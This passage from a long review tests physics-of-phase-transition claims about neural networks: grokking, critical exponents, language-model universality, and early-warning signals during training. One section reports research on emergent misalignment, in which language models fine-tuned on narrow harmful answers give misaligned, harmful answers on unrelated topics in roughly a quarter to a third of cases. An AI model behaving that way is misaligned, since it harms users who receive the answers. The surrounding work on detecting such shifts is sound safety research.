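| 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The two curves cross at the critical temperature, so you can read it off the graph without knowing it beforehand. In a crossover, the curves have no such fixed crossing point.

The third test is whether fluctuations grow without limit as spins are added. Physicists measure this by multiplying the variance of m by the number of spins. At the critical temperature of the mean-field magnet, the product is about 117 for 10,000 spins and 1,170 for a million. In the Ising line, which has no transition above zero temperature, the product levels off, reaching about 7.4 when the temperature equals the coupling.

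It makes sense to ask about the order of the transition only after that. At a first-order transition, two states coexist, so measurements fall into two groups and the cumulant U can become strongly negative. For example, if m is 0 in nine measurements out of ten and 1 in the tenth, U is about −2.3.

### Grokking as a test case

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to grokking. The task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a prime p. For p = 97, the answer to 60 + 50 is 13. The network trains on a fraction f of the p² possible questions and is tested on the rest. Grokking is the late, sudden success on that test.

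The control parameter is f, and the size variable is p. The researchers recorded the network's internal vectors on questions it had not trained on and found the main directions in which these vectors vary. Their order parameter, the "head–tail contrast", is the logarithm of the ratio of the variation in the five strongest directions to the variation in all the others. It is 0 if the five directions account for half the variation and 4.6 if they account for 99 per cent. It rises when the network's internal representation condenses into a few patterns, a change that earlier work on modular arithmetic had linked to grokking.

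Bi and colleagues used the same transformer architecture throughout, with two layers, four attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers. They trained it 50 times for every combination of p and f, each time from different random starting weights. They began with a coarse grid of combinations, then used a finer one with larger primes.

| | Coarse grid | Finer grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
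| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Fraction at which the cumulant curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The contrast rose more steeply with f for larger primes, and the cumulant curves crossed near a common fraction that did not drift significantly as p grew. For the fluctuation test, Bi and colleagues fitted two curves to the peak variance at each size, a power law that grows without limit and a curve that levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable constants. Both curves have two constants, so the AIC difference depends only on how closely each one fits. If each prime supplied one peak,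 a difference of 11.4 over 13 primes means that the squared errors of the levelling curve were about 2.4 times those of the power law, and a difference of 16.8 over six primes means that they were about 16 times as large. Subtraction and multiplication also favoured the power law on the coarse grid, by 9.2 and 8.7.

Bi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting behaves like a phase transition rather than a smooth crossover. They also list the results that would have refuted this conclusion: curves that did not sharpen, crossings that drifted, fluctuations that levelled off, or a shared crossing that disappeared on the finer grid. Few papers that call a change in a neural network a phase transition specify what results would refute the claim.

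### Is p a size?

Increasing p changes the task, whereas adding spins to a magnet changes the magnet itself. As p grows, a network of fixed size has more possible answers to distinguish and more questions to learn from. Bi and colleagues defend varying p on the ground that it stays within one family of tasks, whereas changing the network's width or depth would change the kind of model. They accept that if p grew far enough, a network with vectors of 128 numbers would run out of capacity. This network therefore could not approach the limit of infinite p. Even a perfect result would describe harder tasks in a fixed network, which is almost the reverse of the question about scale in language models.

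Larger tasks also got far less training per question, because every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. At f = 0.4, a network with p = 53 has about 1,100 training questions and can go through them more than 13,000 times. With p = 397 it has about 63,000 and can go through them only about 325 times. A run that would have grokked after 60,000 steps counts as one that never did, so the boundary near 0.4 might partly be the fraction at which grokking happens within the time allowed. Repeating a few sizes with ten times as many steps would show whether the boundary moves.

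The shift of the crossing from 0.390 to 0.418 fits this worry, because the finer grid used larger primes, but it could also come from how the crossing was estimated. The nearest fractions on the coarse grid were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, so the researchers had to interpolate across wide gaps. They also kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch. An earlier analysis of the same coarse sweep put the crossing for addition at 0.411. The boundary is therefore at around two fifths of the questions, but these estimates are not precise to the third decimal place.

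All 50 runs at each combination also shared one random split of the questions into training and test sets. An unlucky split would shift all 50 runs together, so the spread between them would not reveal it.

### Problems with the measure and the rival model

The head–tail contrast is a less natural order parameter than magnetisation, whose zero is fixed by the symmetry between up and down. The contrast has no such symmetry, and the cumulant depends on where zero is. If half the runs have a contrast of 2 and half have 6, the cumulant is 0.45. Subtracting 4 from every measurement raises it to 0.67, although the runs haven't changed. Bi and colleagues reply that crossings remain meaningful if the measure follows a single scaling formula at all sizes. That is reasonable for a quantity that follows a power law. But the contrast is a logarithm. If the underlying ratio grew as a power of p, the contrast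 would shift by a constant from one size to the next, and such a shift changes the cumulant. Counting three leading directions instead of five gave consistent crossings, but counting ten weakened the separation.

The fluctuation test also differs from the physicists' version. In a magnet, m stays between −1 and 1, so its variance can grow without limit only when multiplied by the number of spins. Bi and colleagues multiplied by the number of runs, which is 50 at every size, so growth in their peak means that the runs moved further apart as p increased. The contrast has no upper limit, and this could happen simply because successful runs reach higher values on larger tasks. If all the contrasts doubled, the variance would quadruple.

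The comparison with a crossover uses one formula, a constant times 1 − e^(−bp), which rises fastest at the start and then flattens. Many smooth changes instead grow slowly, then quickly, and then level off. Over a range that ends before the levelling, such a curve would look much like a power law. The primes run from 53 to 397, a factor of 7.5. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested against a simple saturating curve, not every possible crossover. Their results seem to rule out one kind of crossover over a short range of sizes.

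### First-order, continuous or glassy

According to Bi and colleagues, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel used a mean-field calculation in 2024 to argue that grokking in a two-layer network is a first-order transition. Lavie and colleagues studied a different task, the copying head, and also calculated a first-order transition in the number of training examples. In the grokking experiment, the cumulants for the two largest primes were negative on the finer grid, which would fit a first-order transition.

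However, the 50 runs at each setting did not fall into two groups, as they should if two states coexist. Bi and colleagues looked at p = 307 and p = 397 close to the boundary and found a single peak in each case. Their test for two groups required a gap between them and a balanced number of runs on each side, so it would miss a few outlying runs. A few such runs are enough to make the cumulant negative. If 48 runs had a contrast of 1 and two had a contrast of 8, the cumulant would be −3.4. The negative values could therefore come from a jump or from a few unusual runs, and the researchers leave the order of the transition unresolved.

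They also tried and failed to obtain critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a continuous transition (1/2 for the magnetisation of the mean-field magnet). Their estimates of the exponent that controls how fast the transition sharpens ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which sizes they compared. One way of collapsing all the curves onto a single curve fitted too well, which suggested overfitting or too narrow a range of sizes.

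Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of glass rather than a phase transition. A glass-forming liquid slows as it cools until it stops flowing, but its equilibrium state need not change abruptly. Bi and colleagues answer that general slowness would not naturally explain why the curves cross at a shared point and sharpen with p. But the 40,000-step limit weakens this answer, because stopping a slow process at a fixed time can also produce a boundary between runs that finished and runs that did not. Longer training runs would help test the two explanations.

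### Critical exponents from training time

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a set of five critical exponents for grokking, something Bi and colleagues could not obtain. If reliable, this would be a much stronger result than a sharpening curve, because exponents determine a transition's universality class.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to do addition modulo 97, using half of the questions, and repeated the training 30 times. The control parameter is the training epoch, meaning the number of passes through the training questions, and the order parameter is the sum of the squared weights. A second control parameter, weight decay, continually shrinks the weights and corresponds to a magnetic field. All 30 networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on new questions between epochs 170 and 182. Accuracy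 rose fastest at epoch 145, which the researchers take as the critical point.

They estimated the exponents directly by fitting power laws to quantities measured during training. They also estimated them indirectly with the renormalisation group, a method from physics that repeatedly merges neighbouring spins into blocks and tracks how the couplings between blocks change. If merging pairs makes a small deviation from the critical point grow by a factor Λ, then log₂ Λ gives one of two numbers that determine all the exponents.

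Neurons have no natural neighbours, so the researchers had to define them. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts through the training loss, arranged the 500 neurons in a line with strongly interacting ones close together, and merged adjacent pairs. The change in couplings gave factors of 1.57 and −1.62. They attribute the minus sign to their simplified description, which keeps only two average couplings, and use only the magnitudes.

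| What the exponent describes | Direct fit | Renormalisation | Renormalisation with one shared factor of 1.59 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in the variance of the loss | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.51 |
| Growth of the order parameter | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.49 |
| Decline in the variance of the squared weights | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.51 |
| Growth of the correlation length | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.49 |
| Response to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.05 |

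The first two columns of numbers differ by 1 to 10 per cent. The five exponents are not independent predictions, because they are all derived from two factors, and those factors are nearly equal. Setting both to 1.59, as in the last column, matches the direct fits about as well, so the evidence is closer to agreement on one number than on five.

That number also rests on very little data. The researchers measured couplings at 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, then fitted a formula that gave most weight to the combinations nearest the centre. The central point has 64 per cent of the total weight, and together with its four nearest neighbours it has 97 per cent. Each half of the fit estimates three constants from data equivalent to little more than two equally weighted points. The published exponents have no error bars.

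The direct fits have weaknesses of their own:

- **Range:** Three of them cover distances from the critical point that vary only about threefold, whereas physicists prefer several powers of ten. Over a threefold range, many smooth curves look like a power law.
- **Timing:** The fit for the order parameter covers epochs 180 to 256, by which time nearly all the networks had already grokked.
- **Peak:** The variance of the squared weights, which should be greatest at the critical point, peaks at epoch 118. Finite systems can peak somewhat off the critical point, but this is almost a fifth of the way back to the start of training.

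Treating the neurons as a chain is also a problem. The one-dimensional Ising model, where only neighbours interact, has no phase transition above zero temperature. In the chain of neurons, the closest 2.5 per cent of pairs interact only 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest 2.5 per cent, so nearly every neuron interacts with every other. Chen and colleagues note that the formula linking the exponents to the system's dimension assumes short-range interactions.

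Chen and colleagues' best evidence comes from 350 training runs with seven values of p, not from the chain. The relative spread in the epoch at which networks reached 50 per cent accuracy fell as p to the power −0.71, close to the predicted −0.69, and the curves for different p lined up after rescaling. But the spread can narrow without a critical point. In a process made of many independent small steps, the relative spread of the total duration falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The calculation finds the exponent by merging neurons but checks it by varying p, and they state the link between these two notions of size as a hypothesis.

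Above all, epoch measures time. A physicist who varies temperature lets the magnet settle at each value before measuring it, but these networks were still changing at every epoch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trained models are not strictly samples from equilibrium. They describe their account as an effective one, and without equilibrium it can't be more than that.

### Image classifiers and missing neurons

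Outside grokking, some experiments at least vary network size separately from the control parameter. Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, added increasing amounts of random noise to images and measured how well networks of different sizes could still classify them. The control parameter is the amount of noise, and size is the number of parameters. Eight networks with 5.3 to 66 million parameters lost their accuracy at the same critical noise, and the larger ones lost it more abruptly. Among smaller networks covering a thousandfold range of sizes, the width of the transition fell roughly as size to the power −0.27, which means that a network with a thousand times as many parameters has a transition about 6.5 times narrower.

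This is a proper test of sharpening, but the shared critical point may reflect the images more than the networks. Under the experiment's noise schedule, an image at the critical step keeps only about 3 per cent of its original strength, too little for any classifier to recognise it. Seidler and Abel hoped to find universality, meaning that differently designed networks follow the same scaling. They lacked the computing power to test enough designs, so universality remains their hypothesis.

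Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, switched off random neurons in small networks that read handwritten digits. The control parameters were the shares of neurons switched off during training and during testing, and the size variable was the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000. When few neurons were missing, the loss fell as the training set grew. When many were missing only at test time, the loss rose with more data. The loss curves for different amounts of data crossed near one point, which was at about 60 per cent off in testing when 10 per cent were off in training.

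Some crossing is inevitable when more data helps on one side and hurts on the other, so the evidence is how closely all the crossings coincide. Pan and colleagues conjecture that the change resembles a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, an unusual kind where the distance over which parts stay correlated grows faster than any power law near the critical point. Their training sets differ in size by only a factor of six, which makes this hard to distinguish from an ordinary continuous transition. As with grokking, the network stayed the same size as the data grew, although they found the same phases at several widths and depths.

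### Universality claims for language models

The evidence is weakest for claims about language models. In *Infrared Relaxation Modes and the Emergence of Collective Order in Neural Dynamics*, Chae (2026) derives a theory of how slowly fading disturbances make collective order easier, then looks for signs of it in Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. A quantity related to these disturbances rose to a peak early in training and then fell. Chae fitted the peak with a formula that has seven adjustable constants, one of them a critical exponent. The fit gave an exponent of 0.627 ± 0.510, which Chae calls consistent with the mean-field value of 1, but it is also consistent with 0.2 or 0.5. Chae tested only one model size, so there is no finite-size test, and says that establishing the mechanism needs direct measurements.

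Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, conjecture that language models belong to the same universality class as the O(N) model, a generalisation of the Ising model in which each spin is an arrow with N components. Their control parameter is the temperature of text generation, a setting that makes the choice of each next token more random as it is raised. They had six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, write 1,024 tokens at various temperatures, and calculated an "energy" that is low when the tokens in a text are strongly related. In every model, the way the energy varied with temperature changed at about 1.2, where the text turned from sensible to nonsensical.

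Sun and Haghighat fitted an exponent α to each energy curve and got values between 0.49 and 0.62. A formula for the O(N) model, d = 2(2 − α)/(1 − α), converts these exponents into dimensions between 5.9 and 7.3. But the formula turns any exponent between 0 and 1 into some dimension above 4, so almost no result could have contradicted it. A physicist normally knows a material's dimension beforehand and uses it to predict the exponent. Sun and Haghighat also compared their dimensions with a separate estimate from the generated text, which gives 5.2 to 6.2. The rough agreement is weak support for a claim that should determine exponents precisely.

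They also report a second transition, in model size. Above a temperature of 1.2, the energy of the three smaller models falls again, while that of the three larger ones stays high. They place the change at about 7 billion parameters and call it evidence of an emergent ability to recognise nonsense. However, they tested no models between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a jump and a gradual change would look alike. Model size is also the control parameter here, which leaves no separate quantity to serve as the system size.

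For the temperature transition, however, tokens correspond to spins, so the size of the system is the length of the text. Every text had 1,024 tokens. Researchers could use the same models, with no new training, to generate texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens and test whether the energy curves sharpen around a temperature of 1.2 as the texts get longer.

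## Warning signs before a transition

Finite-size scaling can identify a transition only after researchers have trained networks of several sizes. A developer who wants to stop a training run before a harmful ability appears needs an earlier warning. Physicists can detect some transitions in advance because certain systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as a transition approaches. Ecologists and climate scientists use this effect, called critical slowing down, to look for signs of approaching tipping points.

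### Why recovery slows

Suppose a system's energy is a·m² + m⁴, where m is the order parameter and a is a control parameter that an experimenter gradually lowers. As in the linear attention network, the energy is lowest at m = 0 until a falls below zero, when a second-order transition occurs.

After a small push away from m = 0, the system slides back at a speed assumed to equal the slope. Close to zero the slope is 2am, because the m⁴ term is negligible there. The displacement therefore shrinks to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its initial size in a time of 1/(2a). This recovery time is 5 when a is 0.1 and 50 when a is 0.01. Recovery slows as a falls because the valley gets flatter.

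An observer can detect slow recovery without pushing the system, because random noise constantly displaces it and slow recovery lets the displacements build up. With the same noise, the variance of m is ten times larger at a = 0.01 than at a = 0.1, and the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.82 to 0.98. The average of m stays at zero, so someone watching only the average would notice nothing.

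Recovery times can also show where the transition is. One divided by the recovery time equals 2a, so it falls in a straight line as a decreases. An observer who measures recovery times of 5 at a = 0.1 and 10 at a = 0.05 can extend the line and find that it reaches zero at a = 0.

This works only if the control parameter changes slowly. If a falls by 0.001 per unit of time, then at a = 0.01 the transition is 10 units away but recovery takes 50, so the system no longer keeps up with the change in a. The two times are equal, at about 22, when a ≈ 0.022. The observer can therefore see the recovery time rise from 5 to about 22, but not much further.

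A first-order transition can occur without this warning. Adding a cubic term changes the energy to a·m² − m³ + m⁴. That term is also negligible near m = 0, so the recovery time there is still 1/(2a), but a second valley forms away from zero. At a = 0.25 it lies at m = 0.5 and is exactly as deep as the valley at zero, and for smaller a it is deeper. So the lowest state switches when the recovery time is only 2, barely more than the 1.7 at a = 0.3.

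Whether a real system shows a warning sign then depends on how strong its noise is. At a = 0.25 the ridge between the two valleys is only 0.004 high. Strong noise will carry the system over it soon after the switch, with almost no slowing beforehand. With weak noise, the system stays at m = 0 until that valley flattens out near a = 0, and it slows down on the way, as in the second-order case. The copying transition that Lavie and colleagues calculated for softmax attention is first-order, so it may come without warning.

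Truong and Truong (2025) claim in *Entropy Collapse* that a whole class of systems with strong feedback gives no warning before a transition. Their main AI example is a language model retrained repeatedly on its own output. If the model writes at a temperature below 1, which favours words that were already likely, each round reduces the variety of its output, while a small share β of outside data restores some. They predict that variety collapses suddenly when the feedback strength α, which is 1 divided by the temperature, passes 1/(1 − β). They trained a small transformer under 92 combinations of settings, eight times each, and saw the collapse at a feedback strength about 15 per cent above the predicted value.

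But the paper's own stability calculation undermines the claim about warnings. Each round multiplies a small departure from an even spread of words by (1 − β)α, and the threshold is where this factor reaches 1. With β = 0.003, a departure takes about 9 rounds to shrink by a factor of e when α is 0.9, and about 77 when α is 0.99. This slower recovery near the threshold is critical slowing down, and it occurs even though the collapse that follows is a jump.

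### A heat capacity for losses

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, built a warning signal for training on this theory. They choose a set of probe examples, record the model's loss on each one at regular intervals, and calculate how the losses have varied together over a sliding window of recent recordings. The calculation breaks the fluctuations down into independent patterns, each with a strength. Their signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of those strengths. (In physics, heat capacity is proportional to the variance of a system's energy.)

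If the losses on 100 examples fluctuate independently, each with a variance of 1, every pattern has a strength of 1 and the heat capacity is 0. If all 100 losses rise and fall by the same amounts, one pattern has a strength of 100, the others have none, and the heat capacity is 99. A new ability should affect many examples at once, so the losses on those examples may start to move together while the optimiser is still finding it, before the model can use it.

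According to the abstract, the paper proves that the signal gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down, and tests it in four settings: simplified networks without nonlinear units, induction heads, grokking, and a harmful change during fine-tuning. One of the researchers writes in the blog post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* that the method worked in nearly all of these settings without tuning. This counts in its favour, because researchers can make a measure fit by adjusting it to each case. But almost all the tests were on known transitions, so the researchers already knew where the signal should rise.

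*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) objects that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a simpler method. The paper's own similar signal, computed without labels, failed when it was tested again. This doesn't show that the heat capacity would fail too, but it shows that a signal of this type can look good at first and then fail on new runs.

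It is also unclear whether the signal detects critical slowing down. The blog post argues that first-order transitions give no early warning in general, then illustrates the heat capacity with a transition it classes as first-order. In this example, training finds a narrow valley in the loss landscape, and the losses begin to move together as the network enters it, so a rise in the heat capacity means that learning has already begun. A developer might still find that useful, but the proof for second-order transitions wouldn't apply.

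A reader of the post asked whether gradual learning would also trigger the signal. By the signal's definition it would, at least to some extent. If the losses on 100 examples all fall steadily over the window, they move together and a single pattern dominates. Separating slow, harmless improvement from a coming jump would require a threshold, and choosing one requires many runs in which no jump occurs.

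The choice of probe examples is another difficulty, as the post acknowledges. If an ability affects one example in a thousand, a random set of 200 has an 82 per cent chance of including no affected examples, in which case the signal will miss the change. Choosing the examples deliberately solves this only for abilities that somebody has already thought of.

### When fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned

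The harmful change in Hennick and Corlouer's tests was emergent misalignment. A developer fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a small, specialised dataset) on harmful answers in one narrow field, and the model starts to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The misalignment is called "emergent" because nobody trained the model for the broad behaviour. The amount of fine-tuning varies, while the model's size stays the same.

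*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport respectively, with 168 questions from outside their fields. Each model answered every question eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The paper also measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of a fixed harmful answer relative to a harmless one. In a small validation set, this relative probability rose for nine of ten answer pairs in each model. Because it is continuous, tracking it during fine-tuning might give earlier warning than counting harmful answers, which stay rare until the relative probability has risen a lot.

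According to Truong's *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that the change happens within a narrow window of training steps. In fine-tuning, they froze the models' original weights and trained a very small addition limited to a single direction, which makes it possible to watch that direction form. The window appeared in both the added weights and the models' behaviour, across several model families and sizes. A narrow window does not by itself give advance warning of the change.

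Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch looked for warning signs in the same year. They described the behaviour with several order parameters stated in plain English, which changed at about the same time. Truong reports that these changes came well after a peak in the size of the gradient, the list of adjustments that training makes to the weights at each step. Truong's summary does not include the length of the gap.

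A gap like this can arise without a phase transition. Suppose a model's internal shift towards misalignment follows a smooth curve, s = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and a harmful answer requires ten independent choices, each with probability s. In plain gradient descent, the weights move at a speed proportional to the gradient, so the gradient peaks when s is changing fastest, at t = 0. Only 0.1 per cent of answers are harmful at that point, and the share doesn't reach half until t ≈ 2.6. The internal shift takes 4.4 units of time to go from 10 to 90 per cent, so a lead of 2.6 units is long enough to make the peak look like a warning, although the shift is already half finished by then. This is the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described, with training time in place of model size.

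A developer could still use the peak to stop fine-tuning before the behaviour appears. This doesn't require choosing a critical value, but the developer can't recognise a peak until the gradient has started to fall, which uses up part of the lead time. False alarms are the greater worry. The curve above describes learning a harmless skill equally well, so fine-tuning on good medical advice might also produce a peak. The developer would have to tell the two cases apart by the size of the peak or the direction of the gradient.

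Truong suggests that the delay should grow with the logarithm of the number of basic representations a model uses. If so, researchers could use smaller models to predict the delay in larger ones. Truong calls this relationship a conjecture, and the paper contains no experiments.

### A threshold that every run crosses

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a warning signal that needs no labels. During training, a small program fits clusters to the network's internal vectors without affecting the network. Its precision setting determines how tightly packed each cluster is assumed to be. At low precision, all the cluster centres sit at the average of the vectors. Above a critical precision, this arrangement becomes unstable and the centres move apart. The critical precision is 1 divided by the variance of the vectors in their most spread-out direction. If that variance is 4, the critical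 precision is 0.25, so the program finds one cluster at a precision of 0.1 and can find several at 0.5.

The warning sign is the ratio of the precision to its critical value, with a theoretical threshold of 1. The equation for the distance between the centres has the same form as the equation for motion in the energy a·m² + m⁴, where the coefficient a is negative once the ratio exceeds 1. Yang's theory predicts that structure becomes possible when the ratio passes 1, but may take much longer to become visible.

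In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, the ratio passed 1 almost immediately, thousands of steps before grokking. Each row of the table averages three runs with a modulus of 97.

| Weight decay | Share of questions used in training | Step at which the ratio passes 1 | Step of grokking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 30% | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 30% | 36 | none by step 50,000 |
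| 1.0 | 50% | 54 | 1,250 |

Yang concludes that the ratio can be used by step 100 to identify a network as eligible to grok, about 8,400 steps before its accuracy on new questions shows any sign of grokking. The threshold comes from theory, so Yang could not have adjusted it to fit the results. But the ratio also crossed the threshold in all three runs without weight decay, which did not grok, and it rose higher in those runs than in any that did. Among the runs with a weight decay of 1.0, those trained on half the questions crossed the threshold later than the others but grokked much sooner.

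The crossing therefore gives almost no information about when grokking will happen. Yang adds a formula in which the time to grokking is proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23. It fits the six nonzero weight decays to within about a third, but its predictions come entirely from the weight decay, since the crossing happens at about the same step for every value. The three false alarms are also uncertain, because Yang stopped the runs without weight decay after 50,000 steps. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 needed about 147,000 steps to grok, so some of the stopped runs might have grokked later.

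Yang also tested the ratio on DINO, a method for training image networks without labels. One network trained normally for 50 epochs on small photographs in ten classes, and four others trained with one component removed or altered. Two of these collapsed from the start, so the ratio could give no advance warning. In a third, which lacked a step that sharpens the network's outputs, the ratio departed from that of the normal run at epoch 2, eight epochs before the accuracy of its clusters did. That network ended at about 25 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for the normal run.

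The last network trained on batches of 32 images instead of 256. Its ratio also departed from the normal run's at epoch 2, but it ended at about 70 per cent, better than the normal run. So an early departure showed that training had changed, but not necessarily for the worse. Yang chose both thresholds for a departure after seeing the results and trained only one network per condition, so two normal runs might differ by as much. Yang acknowledges both limits and asks for tests with many runs. The method also needs a normal run for comparison, which the developer of a very large model wouldn't have.

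The most reliable forecast in "Feature Lottery?" concerns the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal vectors into thousands of separate features. Yang ranked the features of one autoencoder after 1,000 of its 20,000 training steps by how consistently each responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. The top tenth ended with a consistency of 0.82, and the bottom tenth with 0.47. The ranking had some predictive value in three repeated runs, in two designs and at six sizes from 256 to 8,192 features. This shows that features which start out consistent tend to stay so, but it gives no warning of a coming change.

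### Lead times and false alarms

Other researchers have tried to predict grokking from different signals. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. The task was SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs at five learning rates, 12 grokked, and the defect spiked beforehand in 11 of those 12. The lead time was 53 per cent of the time to grokking at the fastest learning rate and 97 per cent at the slowest.

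These percentages overstate how useful the spike is as a warning. The spike came at about step 800 in the fastest runs and step 3,000 in the slowest, while grokking came at about step 1,700 and step 115,000. The time of the spike varied fourfold and the time of grokking almost seventyfold, so the spike alone is a poor guide to when the change will happen. For the slowest runs, the paper's formula, lead time = 0.149 × (time to grokking)^1.18, gives an impossible lead of about 140,000 steps for a change that occurred at step 115,000. Only one run never grokked, so the experiment can't measure how often the spike gives a false alarm.

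*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) includes runs that failed to grok and tests six network widths, from 24 to 128. It tracks a quantity called D, which falls below 1 at about the moment of grokking. D could distinguish, 100 to 200 epochs in advance, the networks that would grok from those that would not. But the crossing is visible only when the researchers align the runs by the epoch at which each one grokked, because the time to grokking varies about tenfold between runs. Nobody can align runs this way before they grok, so a usable alarm would need a rule that works without the alignment.

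*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) has the fairest design, evaluating its detector on random seeds reserved for testing and reporting both lead times and false alarms. Lower thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones, and higher thresholds missed some transitions or caught them late. The test set had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, so even a threshold that raised no false alarms in those 12 runs could have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 22 per cent. The paper counts grokking as starting when accuracy on new questions first passes 99 per cent, so part of any lead time may be the climb to that level.

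All of these signals are measured during the training run they are meant to forecast. Even the tests at several widths do not predict what a larger model will do before anyone trains it. Forecasting across sizes would require something like the straight line of inverse recovery times, but measured in finished models of increasing size and extrapolated to the size at which the line reaches zero.

A warning signal also has to predict a transition better than the training set-up alone does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes how Aoyama and Wilcox used the batch size, passage length and word-pair statistics to predict when induction heads form. A developer knows all of these before training starts. In five public models, induction heads formed after the same number of training tokens. This method can't explain why two runs with identical settings differ, so a signal measured during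 the run could still add information.

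## How forecasts drawn from the analogy have fared

One of the earliest forecasts about AI drawn from the physics of phase transitions dates from 1987. In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly once their connectivity passed a critical value. They had in mind the AI of their time, mostly networks of linked concepts and programs that search through possible moves.

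### Links in a random network

The threshold they relied on appears in random graphs, which are sets of nodes linked at random. Each link counts for both nodes it joins, so 100 nodes with 50 links average one link each.

Suppose a share S of the nodes belongs to the largest connected part. A node lies outside that part only if none of its links leads into it. If nodes have z links on average, about zS of them lead in, and the chance that a given node has no such link is e^(−zS). The share therefore satisfies an equation that Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001), in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, derive as a special case of a more general theory:

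S = 1 − e^(−zS)

As in the magnet's equation, the unknown appears on both sides, and zero is always a solution. A positive solution exists only when z is above 1. In a very large network, the largest connected part contains practically 0 per cent of the nodes at 0.9 links per node, 18 per cent at 1.1, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2. The share grows continuously from zero with a kink at z = 1, so the transition is second-order. The transition is less sharp in small networks. At the threshold, the size of the largest part is proportional to n^(2/3) in a network of n nodes, so its share of the nodes is about 20 times smaller with a million nodes than with a hundred.

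Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, tested the forecast on a method used in both AI programs and models of human memory. To find the concepts most closely related to a given concept, a program feeds activity into that concept's node. At each step, every node loses a share γ of its activity and passes α times its activity to its neighbours. If every node has a link and the input is 1 per step, the total activity settles at 1/(γ − α). That is 5 when α is 0.4 and γ is 0.6, and 25 when they are 0.48 and 0.52. When they are equal, the total never settles. The theory has two thresholds. Activity grows without limit over time when α exceeds γ, and it also spreads through the whole network only if there is more than one link per node.

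The experiments used networks of 100 nodes and 25 trials each. As the number of links increased from 20 to 100, the share of active nodes rose smoothly, as the researchers expected at that size, but its relative fluctuations peaked at about the predicted 50 links. When they raised α and lowered γ in small steps, total activity rose sharply where the two became equal, and the network took longer to settle as it approached that point.

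Shrager and colleagues noted that researchers usually ran small networks and assumed the findings would hold for large ones, a habit Steinhardt criticised 35 years later. Their forecast was correct for the networks they described but has little bearing on modern ones. In the dense layers of a transformer, each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so the network starts with hundreds or thousands of links per unit and never crosses the threshold of one.

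### Searches that explode

Huberman and Hogg applied similar mathematics to search programs. Luu (2017) describes their model in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*. A program looks for a goal at the bottom of a tree. Suppose every node has ten branches, and each node on the correct path has only one right branch. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, discards most of the wrong branches without searching them. If 9 per cent of them survive, each wrong node leads to 0.9 more on average and every detour eventually dies out, but if 11 per cent survive, each leads to 1.1 and detours grow.

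The table gives the average number of nodes the program examines, assuming that at each level it tries half of the surviving wrong branches before the right one.

| Wrong branches that survive | Wrong nodes each one leads to | Nodes examined, tree 100 levels deep | Nodes examined, tree 1,000 levels deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 460 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2,300 | 230,000 |
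| 11% | 1.1 | 680,000 | about 10^43 |

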